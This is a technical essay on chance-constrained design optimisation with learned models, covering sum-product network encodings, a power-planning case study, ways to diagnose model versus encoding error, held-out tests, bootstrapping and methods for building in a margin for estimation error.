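Němeček, Pevný and Mareček (2024), in *Generating Likely Counterfactuals Using Sum-Product Networks*, replaced that sum with its largest term. They wanted to tell a rejected loan applicant, for example, which small changes to the application would have led to approval. They used an SPN to keep the suggested application plausible, either by requiring a high enough likelihood or by rewarding a high one. If a sum node has c children, the true sum lies between its largest term and c times that term, so using the largest term understates the logarithm of the sum by at most ln c. A yes-or-no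 variable for each child lets the solver select the largest term.

An understated likelihood is harmless in that application because if the understated value meets the threshold, the true likelihood does too. Němeček and colleagues also found the approximation surprisingly tight. On three datasets, the average error in the log-likelihood was 0.09, 0.23 and 0.53, and they describe the largest as 2.92% of the log-likelihood.

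A chance constraint has much less room for error. An error of 0.53 in the logarithm means the largest term contains only about 59% of the likelihood. With a 5% limit on failures, the whole allowance is only 0.051 in the logarithm, since the logarithm of 0.95 is −0.051. Even an error of 0.09 exceeds that, unless similar errors in the numerator and denominator cancel.

Averaging over the weather can make the maximum even less accurate. París and colleagues point out that in some networks only one child of each sum node contributes when every variable is known, but several can contribute when some values are missing. For example, a sum node that covers only weather variables should equal 1 once the weather is averaged out. If it has two equally weighted children, taking the maximum gives 0.5 instead. A modeller can remove such a node beforehand, but cannot remove one that also covers the design.

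Cuadrado and colleagues call this encoding SPN-Max and compare it with a more detailed one, SPN-Piecewise, which works in four steps:

1. Subtract the largest logarithm from all the others, so that every remaining value is zero or below.
2. Approximate the exponential of each value with five straight segments, and round anything below 0.001 to zero.
3. Add up the results and approximate the logarithm of the total with another five segments.
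4. Add the largest logarithm back.

SPN-Piecewise keeps the smaller terms, at the price of a more complicated problem for the solver.

### The experiment

Cuadrado and colleagues trained SPNs on 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the data, or 4,500 to 45,000 realisations. They ran 30 trials at each level. In each trial they drew a random sample of that size, trained an SPN and solved for the cheapest design that met the 95% requirement. They tuned the training settings with an automated search of 500 attempts and kept the settings that gave the highest likelihood on validation data.

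They also ran two versions of the scenario approach, GEP10 and GEP50, named after generation expansion planning. GEP10 takes ten scenarios from the available data and finds the cheapest design that is adequate in all of them. GEP50 does the same with fifty.

The reference estimates, taken from the full dataset, gave the best design, marked with a gold star, and the boundary between designs that meet the 95% requirement and those that break it.

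### What the models and designs looked like

Heat maps compare the adequacy probabilities from each method, with designs laid out by capacity. The exact SPN came closer to the reference as the training data grew. SPN-Max had the right general shape, but its error increased with the size of the network. SPN-Piecewise corrected much of this error and, according to the caption, reproduced the reference most accurately. If it was more accurate than even the exact SPN, some of SPN-Piecewise's encoding error must have offset estimation error, because SPN-Piecewise only approximates the exact SPN.

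More data did not always help. Cuadrado and colleagues report that a small sample gives only a coarse picture, which may be enough to find a safe region, and that the estimates can get worse at intermediate amounts such as 50% before they improve again. They attribute this to a process of refinement. Tuning is another possible cause. According to the first version of the paper, they ran one search for settings at each data level, so an unlucky choice at 50% would have affected all 30 trials there. Choosing the settings by likelihood adds to this risk, because a network can score well on weather and demand and still estimate adequacy poorly near the 95% boundary.

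The designs from GEP10 varied widely in capacity and cost between trials and could not be relied on to meet the requirement. GEP50's designs were more consistent and usually cost more than the reference optimum, but their average was close to the boundary, where a modest error is enough to make a design unsafe. Both results are unsurprising because, with two decision variables, the scenario bound on the chance of an unsafe design is about 91% for ten scenarios and 28% for fifty.

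The SPN-based methods tended to produce larger, more expensive designs, which varied less across trials and data levels. Cuadrado and colleagues attribute this caution partly to imperfect fitting and partly to the encoding. They suggest that the simplified sum nodes act as a kind of regularisation, and say the caution helped keep the designs within the limit.

The caption to the plot of chosen designs, however, describes some methods that look safe by their own estimates but select designs beyond the true safety boundary. It calls this "calibration overconfidence". In the notation used earlier, these designs have V_S(x) ≤ ε and V(x) > ε, so the failure occurs in a published planning problem.

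The caption doesn't name the methods, but the main text suggests that the scenario-based ones are more likely responsible, since a GEP10 design looks safe by its own standard whenever it works in all ten of its scenarios. Cuadrado and colleagues don't count violations for any method, so the study illustrates the failure but doesn't measure how often it happens. Even if a method produced no unsafe design in 30 independent trials, its true rate of unsafe designs could still be as high as 9.5% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval).

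Neither version of the paper reports costs for each method. The first version concludes that the SPN approach is safer and cheaper in the long term, because shortfalls add to operating costs. The revised version says only that it could be more reliable and potentially more cost-effective. The experiments can't show whether it is cheaper, because the objective left out operating costs.

### An uneven comparison

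The smallest SPN training set had 4,500 realisations, 450 times as many as the scenarios in GEP10 and 90 times as many as in GEP50. At the largest data level, the ratios are 4,500 and 900. The SPN-based methods may therefore have been more consistent because they used more data, regardless of how good the model is.

These ratios overstate the imbalance, because a scenario provides more information than a labelled realisation. A scenario describes one day, and the optimiser can test every design on it. A labelled realisation shows only whether one design coped with one day. If the simulator had spread its work evenly over 100 designs, the smallest training set would contain 45 labels per design. The network can also learn about a design from the labels of similar designs, so 45 understates the information it has about each one.

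Scenario methods could also have used more of the data. With tens of thousands of simulated days available, a planner would stop at fifty scenarios only to save computing time, but Luedtke and Ahmed's transport problem took at most half an hour with 10,000 scenarios. A fairer test would give both approaches the same simulated days and let the scenario method's plan fail on a few of them.

The planner could also do without the encodings in a problem this small. The heat maps contain the exact SPN's adequacy probability for a grid of designs, so the planner could choose the cheapest design on the grid that passes and avoid encoding error. SPN-Max and SPN-Piecewise become necessary when a problem has too many designs to list.

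The SPN trials vary little partly because of how the data were sampled. All 30 trials at a given level drew from the same 45,000 realisations, so at high percentages they shared most of their data. If the draws were without replacement, the standard deviation of the sample mean across trials would be √(1 − f) times its value with fresh data for each trial, where f is the share of the dataset in each sample.

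| Share of dataset | Realisations | Spread relative to fresh data |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4,500 | 95% |
| 25% | 11,250 | 87% |
| 50% | 22,500 | 71% |
| 75% | 33,750 | 50% |
| 100% | 45,000 | 0% |

An SPN is more complicated than an average, but the same principle applies. At 100%, every trial used the same data, so any variation came from randomness in training. The samples for GEP10 and GEP50 were so small that they hardly overlapped between trials. The spread in their results therefore reflects nearly the full effect of a new dataset.

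The reference comes from the same data that trained the networks, so at 100% the heat maps compare a model with its own training set. Close agreement there shows that the network fits that data, but it is little evidence that the network would fit new days. Some of the improvement with more data may also come from the growing overlap between the training set and the reference.

The reference also has sampling error. If the 45,000 realisations covered 100 designs evenly, each would have 450, and the estimated failure rate of a design that truly fails 5% of the time would have a standard error of about one percentage point. A design that appears to be exactly on the boundary could then have a true failure rate of 3% or 7%. The selection effect also applies to the starred design, because it is the cheapest one that passes on this data. The first version called it the "ground truth optimum".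 The revised version more carefully calls it the optimum according to the best available estimate.

These results are for simulated days. Whether designs would fail as often in a real power system depends on how well the simulator represents weather, demand and equipment, which the experiment doesn't test. The case is also a poor guide to planning with twenty or fifty records, because even its smallest training set is far larger.

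### Does taking the maximum make designs safer?

SPN-Max can overestimate the adequacy probability, even though it approximates a sum by its largest term, which is never more than the whole sum. Cuadrado and colleagues note that this lower bound is sufficient when the aim is to maximise a likelihood or a probability. But the adequacy probability is a ratio of two sums, and if the encoding understates both, the ratio can be too high or too low.

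We can check this with the two-component network from earlier. The table shows each method's result for the same design. The piecewise method here approximates each curve with five segments of equal width, whose endpoints lie on the curve.

| Calculation | Adequacy probability | Violation probability | Passes a 5% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact sums | 0.90 | 10.0% | No |
| Maximum in the numerator only | 0.52 | 47.9% | No |
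| Maximum in numerator and denominator | 0.99 | 1.0% | Yes |
| Segments in the numerator only | 0.95 | 4.8% | Yes |
| Segments in numerator and denominator | 0.93 | 6.8% | No |

With the maximum in the numerator only, the calculation is 0.495/0.95. The first component supplies the 0.495, and the second component's 0.36 is dropped. This version never understates the model's violation probability, but it can be too cautious to use. Even if both components were adequate every day, the result would be 0.5/0.95, or 0.53, and the design would fail the test. A design can pass at 95% only if a single path through the network accounts for at least 95% of the density at that design.

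With the maximum in both places, the calculation is 0.495/0.5, or 0.99. The second component drops out, leaving only the adequacy of the first. A design that fails on 10% of days according to the model now appears to fail on 1%. In the extreme case, the first component is always adequate, the second never is, and their densities are almost equal. The model's violation probability is then close to 50%, while the encoded probability is zero.

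The same encoding can also exaggerate the risk. If the first component's adequacy is 0.93 and the second's is 0.99, the exact ratio is 0.958 and the design meets the limit. Using the maximum in both places gives 0.93, so the design fails the limit. The direction of the error depends on whether the component with the largest term is more or less reliable than the others.

An optimiser tends to select designs for which the error makes the risk look smaller than it is. Suppose the less reliable second component has a higher density in cheaper designs. Let r be its density divided by the first component's. The exact ratio is (0.99 + 0.80r)/(1 + r), which is at least 95% only while r is at most 0.27. If the larger term replaces the sum in both the numerator and the denominator, the ratio stays at 0.99 until r reaches 1 and then falls as 0.99/r, so designs pass until r is 1.04. Under the model,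 the cheapest design that passes has a violation probability of 10.7%, more than twice the 5% limit, not counting any estimation error.

A denominator also needs a constraint that a numerator doesn't. The constraints that Cuadrado and colleagues take from the earlier work set an upper bound on the value of each sum node but no lower bound. That is enough in a numerator, where a higher value helps a design pass. In a denominator, a lower value helps, so the solver could lower it without limit and accept any design. Requiring the value to be at least as large as every term in the sum prevents this.

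Cuadrado and colleagues note that a known density of designs can replace the denominator, but they don't specify how their solver handled it. If they used the known density, SPN-Max was cautious by construction and could return a design only where one path dominated. If they used the maximum in both the numerator and the denominator, the caution they observed came from these particular networks and might not carry over to others.

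The limitations section of the first version says that SPN-Max may be conservative or locally imprecise, and that it may introduce overconfidence when several paths contribute substantially to the likelihood, as they do in the two-component network. The revised version drops the word "overconfidence" from this section and refers more generally to approximation errors that can affect calibration and feasibility near the boundary. It keeps the remark about regularisation and adds that the method does not by itself guard against the worst distribution compatible with the data.

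SPN-Piecewise has smaller errors in this example, but it isn't reliably cautious either. The exponential curve bends upwards, so a straight line between two of its points lies above it. In the capacity example, such a line overstated the risk because the curve described the probability of failure. Here the curve feeds into the probability of success, so the line overstates adequacy. The second component's term in the numerator should be 0.73 times the first, but with five segments per curve it is 0.83 times the first. With the exact denominator, the adequacy probability is then 0.952, just enough to pass. Using ten segments per curve lowers it to 0.922, and the design correctly fails.

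## Checking the chosen design and telling modelling error from optimisation error

A design estimated to be safe can still lie beyond the true safety boundary, as some did in the power-planning study. The cause may be a poor model, a crude encoding or both. The planner needs to know which, because more data can improve only the model, and the encoding has to be refined separately.

### Splitting the excess risk

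For a finished design x, the excess over the risk limit is a sum of three differences:

V(x) − ε = [V(x) − V_M(x)] + [V_M(x) − V_S(x)] + [V_S(x) − ε]

Suppose the limit is 5%, the solver reports 4.8%, the exact fitted model gives 6% and the true violation probability is 9%. In percentage points,

4.0 = 3.0 + 1.2 − 0.2

The model error V − V_M is 3.0 points and contains estimation error, misspecification and any selection effect. The encoding error V_M − V_S is 1.2 points. The remaining −0.2 points are solver slack, the risk allowance that the design leaves unused, perhaps because turbines come only in whole units.

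If V_S − ε is positive, the design violates the constraint given to the solver. Solvers accept small violations, which are usually harmless, but a formulation with yes-or-no variables can magnify them. Suppose such a variable marks the scenarios in which the design may fail, and the formulation multiplies it by 10,000. A solver that treats 0.00001 as zero then allows a shortage of 0.1 in a scenario that it counts as a success. The planner should therefore compute V_S from the design instead of copying it from the solver's log.

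The planner can compute V_S and V_M from the model alone, but can only estimate V, and that requires evidence from outside the model. The checks below therefore start with the ones that take the least effort.

### Recomputing the risk under the fitted model

The first check is to compute V_M(x) for the chosen design under the exact fitted model, which needs no new data. A sum-product network can compute it in two upward passes, while most other models need simulation. If V_M is 6%, the standard error of a simulated estimate is 0.24 percentage points with 10,000 draws and 0.024 with a million.

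The draws must be fresh, because the ones the solver used would only reproduce V_S. There can also be far more of them, because they never enter an optimisation problem and so a large number causes no computational difficulty. *Chance-Constrained Optimal Distribution Network Partitioning to Enhance Grid Resilience* (2020) makes this point about dividing up a power grid. In *Optimization for One, Feasibility for Most*, Dumouchelle, Yao and colleagues (2026) checked a thousand designs against a million scenarios in seconds on a graphics processor.

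Their experiments also show how large this part of the error can be. They drew all scenarios from a known distribution, so V_M equalled V and the model error was zero. In one test problem, they picked the most valuable set from 100 items under ten uncertain capacity limits. They used sample average approximation with 1,000 scenarios and allowed the design to fail in a share of them up to the risk limit. On fresh scenarios, only 25% of the designs met a 10% limit, 5% met a 5% limit and none met a 1% limit. A planner who saw such results with a learned model might well have attributed them to model error.

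### Testing on held-out data

Held-out data are records that the planner used neither to fit the model nor to choose the design. The planner can use them to test V directly, regardless of errors in the model or the solver.

The arithmetic is the same as for the scenario approach with one decision variable. An unsafe design gets through n independent records without a failure with probability below (1 − ε)^n, and keeping this at or below 5% requires

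n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − ε)

At 95% confidence, it therefore takes 59 records with no failures to certify a 5% limit, 299 to certify a 1% limit and 2,995 to certify a 0.1% limit. Engineers call this calculation Wilks' formula, after work published in 1941. According to *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017), the German nuclear safety institute introduced it to reactor safety in the early 1990s.

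Unlike in the scenario approach, the number of records needed for a held-out test does not grow with the number of design variables, because the design is fixed before the test begins. *Learning-based Robust Optimization* (Hong, Huang and Lam, 2017) uses this property to build a held-out test into the optimisation.

If some records do produce failures, the planner can use the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) bound. With r failures in n records, the upper bound on V is the probability at which r or fewer failures would happen only 5% of the time. To certify a 5% limit after one failure takes 93 records, after two failures 124, and after three 153. Shang and You (2019), in *A Posteriori Probabilistic Bounds of Convex Scenario Programs with Validation Tests*, compare it with the Chernoff bound, which is easier to compute:

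V(x) ≤ r/n + √(ln(1/β)/(2n))

For ten failures in 100 records and 99.9999% confidence, the exact bound is 30.45% and the Chernoff bound is 36.28%. The difference matters more when failures are rare. After 59 records without a failure, the exact bound at 95% confidence is 5.0%, but the Chernoff bound is 15.9%. The Chernoff bound would need 600 records without a failure to fall to 5%.

Failing the test does not show that a design is unsafe. A design with a true risk of 3% has only a 17% chance of passing 59 records without a failure, and even a design with a 1% risk has only a 55% chance. A larger test is better at separating safe designs from unsafe ones. With 1,000 records and up to 38 failures allowed, the 3% design passes about 94% of the time.

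The exact test is also stricter than its stated confidence at some sample sizes, because the number of allowed failures must be a whole number. *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) calls this a major limitation of Wilks' method. With 92 records, the planner still cannot allow any failures, so the true confidence is 99% instead of 95%.

A repeated test can also disagree with the first. Pál and Makai, in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, object to the 95%/95% rule for reactors because a second search for the tolerance limit gives a higher value with non-negligible probability. If the limit is the largest of 59 simulated values, the largest of a second 59 exceeds it half the time. Both values can be high enough, so this does not contradict the guarantee, but an engineer who presents the first as *the* safe limit may have to explain why the second is higher.

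To find out why a design breaks the chance constraint, the planner compares the observed failure rate with V_M as well as with ε. In the worked example, V is 9% and V_M is 6%. Nine failures in 100 records would be weak evidence of model error, because a design with a 6% risk produces nine or more about 15% of the time. Thirty-six failures in 400 records would be stronger evidence, because the same design produces that many or more only about 1% of the time. Even then, the 95% interval for V runs from about 6% to 12%, so the model error could be between almost zero and six percentage points.

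### When there is too little data to hold out

If the planner fits to five of the ten demands and tests on the other five, the plug-in rule's average violation probability rises from 7.3% to 9.6%, and five tests without a violation show only that V is below 45%. Ten such tests lower the bound to 26%, twenty to 14% and fifty to 5.8%.

Cross-validation uses every record for both fitting and checking. In the leave-one-out version, the planner removes one demand, computes the capacity from the other nine, checks whether that capacity would have met the missing demand, and repeats this for all ten. Without the demand of 230, the average of the rest is 63.3 and the capacity is 190, so the design fails. It succeeds in the other nine cases. One failure in ten is a warning that the planner could not get by testing the design on the data used to fit it. But the evidence is weak, because a procedure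 with a true risk of exactly 5% would fail at least once in ten independent trials 40% of the time. These trials are also not independent, because they share most of their data.

Iyengar and colleagues compare such methods for estimating a decision's expected cost, and their observations also apply to estimating risk. Leave-one-out requires one extra optimisation per record. Dividing the data into a few batches and removing one batch at a time takes less computation but is pessimistic, because each trial design uses noticeably fewer records. With ten demands, leave-one-out tests a nine-record rule whose average violation probability is 7.5%, while five batches of two test an eight-record rule that averages 7.9%. Both figures are averages across datasets, so they can help check a promise about the average violation probability, but not one about the specific design the planner is about to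 build.

### Reusing the held-out set

A planner whose design fails the test will want to change it and try again. Suppose twenty designs each have a true risk of 6% and fail independently of one another. Each design has a 2.6% chance of passing the 59-record test, but the chance that at least one of the twenty passes is 41%.

The earlier bound for a finite list of designs corrects for this: with twenty designs, the zero-failure test takes 117 records instead of 59. For larger tests, Dumouchelle and colleagues use a margin that covers N designs at once:

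√(ln(N/β)/(2n))

For 1,000 designs, a million checking scenarios and β = 5%, the margin is 0.0022, so a design must fail in at most 4.78% of the scenarios to satisfy a 5% limit. With twenty designs and 400 records, the same formula gives a margin of 0.087, which is larger than the limit itself, so the planner has to use exact counts instead.

The margin is valid only if the N designs come from a process that never saw the checking scenarios. If a planner hears only "failed" after each attempt and stops at the first pass, the sequence of designs is still fixed in advance, so counting the attempts is enough. But if the planner looks up which days caused the failures and strengthens the design against them, the held-out set becomes training data, and the number of attempts no longer measures how much the planner has learned from it.

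### Solving again with a better distribution

Sometimes a simulator or a much longer record from a similar site provides a better distribution. The planner can then keep the encoding and the solver, replace the fitted model with this reference distribution and solve again. If the new design is safe under the reference, the error came from the fitted model. If the new design still breaks the limit, the error must come from the encoding or the solver.

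The capacity example illustrates this, with the true distribution as the reference. The encodings are the same as before, but their points are scaled in proportion to the mean, so the tangent now touches the curve at 200 and the straight line joins the points on the curve at 200 and 400.

| Encoding | Capacity, fitted model | True risk | Capacity, true distribution | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
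| Exact curve | 240 | 9.1% | 300 | 5.0% |
| Tangent | 210 | 12.2% | 263 | 7.2% |
| Line joining two points | 277 | 6.3% | 346 | 3.1% |

The tangent gives an unsafe design even with a perfect model. The line gives a safe one, at the price of 46 unnecessary units.

The error decomposition describes one fixed design, but correcting an error changes the design. Solving again after the correction also shows how much the true risk changes as a result. At a capacity of 210, the encoding error is 2.2 points and the model error is 5.0 points. Correcting only the encoding and solving again raises the capacity to 240 and lowers the true risk by 3.1 points, which is more than the encoding error.

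A chosen design that costs less than the reference optimum is unsafe if the reference is right, because every design with a lower cost than the true optimum breaks the limit. In the plots by Dumouchelle and colleagues, designs that cost less than the best known safe one have a negative gap, and these designs violate the constraint. When the reference is only the best safe design found so far, a lower cost suggests a violation but doesn't prove one, since the new design could be both safe and better.

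In the power-planning study, Cuadrado and colleagues used heat maps from their full simulated dataset to distinguish poor probability estimates from poor optimisation. Such a check can only show agreement with the simulator, not with a real power system.

### Comparing the chosen design with random ones

The model's error on the chosen design may be typical of all designs, or the optimiser may have found a design where the error is unusually large. To tell which, the planner needs to compare the chosen design with a control group of designs that have the same estimated risk but that the optimiser did not choose. The planner estimates the true risk of both from the same reference or held-out data.

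In the earlier example with twenty towns, a randomly picked town can serve as the control. Its median true violation probability is 5.5%, compared with 22.0% for the chosen town, so almost all of the excess comes from selection.

Shepard's random portfolios served the same purpose in his study of stock returns. They are easy to generate because any set of weights makes a portfolio. Dumouchelle and colleagues found that in problems with many yes-or-no choices, random solutions rarely land near the boundary between safe and unsafe, so few have the required estimated risk. One remedy is to pick the proportions of a design at random, such as the mix of solar panels and batteries, then scale the whole design up or down until its estimated risk is 5%. Giving the solver random prices would be a poor substitute, because it would still search for the cheapest design that passes and so favour designs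 with underestimated risk.

This comparison needs a good estimate of V for many designs, which held-out data rarely provide. In practice it usually requires a simulator.

### Refitting and optimising on simulated data

A planner with neither a reference nor enough records to hold out can still predict how large the gap is likely to be. The method is a parametric bootstrap of the whole procedure:

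1. Treat the fitted model as if it were the true distribution.
2. Draw n artificial records from it, as many as in the real dataset.
3. Fit a new model to them, encode it and optimise, exactly as with the real data.
4. Compute the new design's violation probability under the original fitted model, which now plays the part of the truth.
5. Repeat many times and compare the average with the limit.

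For the planner with ten demands, the original fitted model has a mean of 80. The formula from Gerrard and Tsanakas does not depend on the mean, so the bootstrap average is 7.3%, the same as the plug-in rule's true average, and 54% of the repeats exceed the limit. The planner learns from the ten records alone that the procedure tends to break its limit, and by roughly how much.

The bootstrap does not reveal the error in this particular design, which is 9.1%. The violation probability varies between repeats with a standard deviation of 6.2 points, so 9.1% is an ordinary result. With this much variation, reducing the standard error of the average to 0.2 points takes about 1,000 repeats, or 500 hours of computing if each optimisation takes half an hour.

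In *Parameter uncertainty and residual estimation risk*, Bignozzi and Tsanakas (2016) measure the gap as the extra capital an insurer must add to its estimate to make the position acceptable. For a limit on the probability of failure, this amount is positive when failures are more frequent than the limit allows. In the capacity example, it is 38 units. The amount depends on the unknown true mean, so they estimate it by plugging in the fitted parameters. Our planner, with a fitted mean of 80, would get 30. A dataset that makes demand look low therefore also makes the shortfall look small.

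The bootstrap has a similar weakness when the planner compares many designs. The twenty towns are identical, but their fitted means differ by chance, and the bootstrap treats these differences as real. Selection has a smaller effect when the options are further apart, as Smith and Winkler's corrected figures show, so the bootstrap tends to understate this effect.

Optimisation errors can also distort the result. *Parameter Estimation and Uncertainty Quantification for Systems Biology Models* (2019) warns that if the fitting algorithm tends to stop at a local minimum near its starting point, the bootstrap estimates will have the same bias. Starting each fit from several points makes this less likely.

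The assumed family causes the most serious trouble. For the planner who fits an exponential distribution to heavy-tailed demand, with 1,000 records and a limit of 0.1%, the bootstrap predicts an average violation probability of 0.102% because it draws its artificial records from the thin-tailed fit. The true probability is about 1.1%. Held-out data would reveal the mismatch, since in 1,000 days the planner would expect one failure and see about eleven. When the measured risk is far above anything the bootstrap produces, estimation error can't explain it, and the planner should suspect either misspecification or held-out records from different conditions. Bignozzi and Tsanakas, in *Model uncertainty in risk capital measurement*, also propose a way to separate the effect of a wrong model from that of uncertain parameters.

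Creating the artificial records by resampling the real data with replacement avoids having to assume a family of distributions. *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models* (2017) does this to estimate how decisions will perform on new data. But resampling cannot produce an event that is missing from the data. If a 20-day record shows the same demand every day, as in the earlier example, so does every resample, and the bootstrap predicts no gap.

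Insurers also use the bootstrap to set capital directly. The 2016 paper *Parameter uncertainty and reserve risk under Solvency II* tested one popular version for claims reserves and found that it does not attain the required confidence level. The bootstrap's predictions are best read as a rough guide to the size of the gap.

### Varying the records and the draws separately

When the solver uses scenarios drawn from a fitted model, its answer depends on both the number of real records and the number of simulated draws. Changing one at a time shows which of them limits the design.

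A planner with 100 records can vary the number used by fitting the model to random subsets of 10, 20 and 50 and testing each design on the records left out. In the capacity example, the average excess over the 5% limit is 2.3 percentage points with 10 records, 1.1 with 20, 0.5 with 50 and 0.2 with 100. Doubling the records roughly halves the excess, which is typical of estimation error. If the model is misspecified, part of the excess remains however many records the planner collects. With the heavy-tailed demand and a 1% limit, the exponential model's excess settles at 1.8 points.

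To vary the draws, the planner keeps the records fixed, raises the number of draws from 1,000 to 10,000 and then to 100,000, and computes V_M exactly for each new design. The difference between V_M and V_S should shrink, but V can rise, as in the earlier example with simulated scenarios. The difference can also shrink slowly. In Dumouchelle and colleagues' tests with non-Gaussian uncertainty and a 1% limit, 65% of the designs from sample average approximation still broke the limit with 10,000 scenarios.

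The power-planning study varied the amount of data, which may also have changed the encoding. More data can produce a larger network, and SPN-Max's error grew with network size. More data could therefore have reduced estimation error while increasing encoding error, which might help explain why the estimates got worse at intermediate amounts of data.

### From pattern to diagnosis

| Pattern | Likely cause |
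|---|---|
| V_S is within the limit, V_M above it | Encoding error, or too few simulated draws |
| V_M is within the limit, V above it by about as much as the bootstrap predicts | Estimation error |
| V is far above anything the bootstrap produces | Misspecification, or test data from different conditions |
| Random designs with the same estimated risk are safe, the chosen one is not | Selection effect |
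| The design is still unsafe after solving with the reference distribution | Encoding error or solver tolerance |
| V is well below the limit and the cost well above the reference optimum | Overcautious model or encoding, or a solver that stopped early |

Several causes can be present at once, and a cautious encoding can hide a model error, as it partly did in the capacity example. If V_S is 4.8%, V_M is 3.0% and V is 5.0%, the design meets its limit exactly even though the model's estimate of the risk is 2.0 points too low. It is therefore worth computing all three probabilities even for a design that passes.

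### Unsafe designs and expensive ones

"Optimisation error" can mean that the solver used the wrong risk or that it failed to find the design with the best objective value. Only using the wrong risk makes a design unsafe. A solver that runs out of time or gets stuck at a local optimum still returns a design that satisfies V_S(x) ≤ ε, but with a worse objective value than necessary.

A better search can raise the true risk. In the example with towns, comparing all twenty instead of stopping at five makes the chosen town riskier, although the solver's estimate of the risk stays at 5%. If a design fails too often because of model error, replacing a slow solver with a fast one won't fix it and may make it worse.

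A conservative method can worsen the objective value, by an amount that varies considerably between problems. Dumouchelle and colleagues tested one that assumes Gaussian uncertainty and divides the joint limit among the separate constraints. When the uncertainty was Gaussian, the method met the limit in every instance, but its average objective value was 1.6% to 7.5% worse than that of the best safe design found by any method, depending on the problem and the limit.

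A held-out test can't detect such waste, because an overbuilt design passes easily. The planner needs a lower bound on the cost of the best safe design. *Chance-Constrained Optimal Distribution Network Partitioning* describes how to get one by solving problems built from sampled scenarios. Suppose each problem lets the design fail in at most a share ε of its scenarios, and this share is a whole number of scenarios. The cheapest safe design then meets the limit with probability at least one half, and when it does, the sampled problem's optimal cost is no higher than that design's cost. After ten independent samples, the second-lowest of the ten optimal costs is therefore a valid lower bound with at least 98.9% confidence. If the chosen design costs 3% more than this bound, no safe design can save more than about 3%. The scenarios must come from the true distribution, and each sampled problem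 must be solved to optimality or its optimal cost replaced by the solver's lower bound. If the scenarios come from the fitted model instead, the bound applies only to designs that are safe under that model.

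## Allowing for estimation error when setting the constraint

The checks in the previous section show whether a finished design fails too often, but most of them need records that a planner with little data doesn't have. A planner can instead leave room for estimation error before optimising. Several methods do this, and they differ in what they guarantee, what they assume and how much they worsen the objective.

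### Aiming at a lower limit

In the capacity example, the planner knows in advance how far the plug-in rule overshoots on average, so the planner can aim lower. Gerrard and Tsanakas solve their failure formula backwards. To fail with average probability ε when fitting an exponential distribution to n records, the planner should aim at

ε* = exp(−n(ε^(−1/n) − 1))

| Wanted on average | Aim at, n = 10 | Extra capacity | Aim at, n = 100 | Extra capacity |
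|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.0% | 17% | 4.8% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 0.29% | 27% | 0.90% | 2.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.005% | 44% | 0.078% | 3.5% |

With ten records, a 5% limit needs a modest correction, but for a 0.1% limit the planner has to aim for about a twentieth of that, or 0.005%.

Gerrard and Tsanakas doubt that an insurance regulator could use this method. The regulator would have to set a different limit for each insurer, based on its records and its family of loss distributions. That would require detailed knowledge of every insurer's model, and insurers with short histories would probably call the differing limits unfair.

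They prefer to keep the limit and change the distribution. The planner starts with a prior distribution over the unknown mean, updates it with the data, and averages the exponential distributions over all the means that remain plausible. The result is called a predictive distribution. If the prior density is proportional to 1/θ and S is the sum of the n records, then

Pr(next demand > y, given the data) = (S/(S + y))^n

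For the ten demands, which add up to 800, this probability equals 5% at y = 279. Aiming at 3.0% with the fitted exponential gives the same capacity. The predictive distribution is an average of light-tailed distributions, but it has a heavy tail because those with the largest plausible means contribute most of the probability far from the centre. A regulator can set the same 5% limit for every insurer, and insurers with fewer records will automatically hold more capital.

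The match depends on the prior. With a prior density proportional to θ^(−ν), the average failure probability is ε^(n/(n + ν − 1)), which equals the limit ε only when ν = 1. For ten records and a 5% limit, a flat prior (ν = 0) gives 3.6%, and ν = 2 gives 6.6%. Gerrard and Tsanakas prove that the prior analogous to ν = 1 meets the limit exactly for a wide class of families, including the Gaussian, lognormal and Weibull. With ten Gaussian records and a 5% limit, a planner using that prior would build 1.92 sample standard deviations above the sample mean instead of 1.645.

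Both methods meet the risk limit only on average over possible samples. At a capacity of 279, the planner in the example still has a true risk of 6.1%, because these ten demands happened to be low. The methods also assume that the chosen family of distributions is correct, so Gerrard and Tsanakas describe their own figures as a possible best case.

Using a predictive distribution for each option also does not correct for the effect of choosing between options. If the company in the earlier example compares twenty towns by their predictive capacities and opens in the cheapest, the median true risk falls from 22% to 17%, still far above 5%. The prior treats each town as unrelated to the others. If the company had reason to believe that all the towns have the same mean demand, it could pool their 200 records, and the selection effect would disappear.

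Pooling records can help even when there is no choice between options. Suppose two insurers with the same exponential loss distribution have ten records each and use the plug-in rule with a 5% limit. Sharing their records lowers each insurer's average failure probability from 7.3% to 6.1%. But they now make the same estimation error, so their failures are correlated, and the probability that both fail stays at 0.53%. When one insurer has more records than the other, pooling also lowers the probability that both fail.

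### Enforcing the constraint over an ambiguity set

A planner who needs the confidence guarantee can build an ambiguity set, a set of distributions compatible with the data, and require the design to meet the limit under all of them. If the set contains the true distribution for at least 95% of datasets, the design is safe for at least 95% of datasets. This holds however the optimiser chooses the design, so the planner needs no separate allowance for the selection effect.

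For the ten demands, a one-sided 95% confidence bound on the mean is 147. The ambiguity set then contains every exponential distribution with a mean up to 147. The largest mean is the worst case for every capacity, so the planner builds 147 × ln 20, or about 442 units. This is the same rule as multiplying the sample average by 5.52, the factor given earlier for the confidence promise.

In most problems the worst distribution changes with the design, which makes the constraint hard to solve. For some ambiguity sets, though, the worst case has a simple form, so the planner only has to enforce a stricter limit under a single distribution.

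The best-known example makes no assumption about the family. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality states that, with probability at least 1 − β, the fraction of records below a threshold differs from the true probability by at most

r = √(ln(2/β)/(2n))

at every threshold at once. The worst distribution within this distance puts r more probability above the chosen capacity than the records do. The planner must therefore keep the observed failure rate at or below ε − r.

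With 1,000 records and β = 5%, r is 4.3 percentage points. Subtracting it from a 5% limit leaves 0.7%, so the planner can tolerate failures in only 7 of the 1,000 records, and the capacity averages 489. Counting failures exactly, as in the earlier table on sampled scenarios, allows 38 failures and an average capacity of 326, with the same confidence and no more assumptions. The inequality's margin is so large because it is the same at every threshold. It has to cover the middle of the distribution, where the observed fraction has a standard error of 1.6 points, compared with only 0.7 points at the 5% level. For a 0.1% limit, r exceeds the limit until the planner has 1.8 million records.

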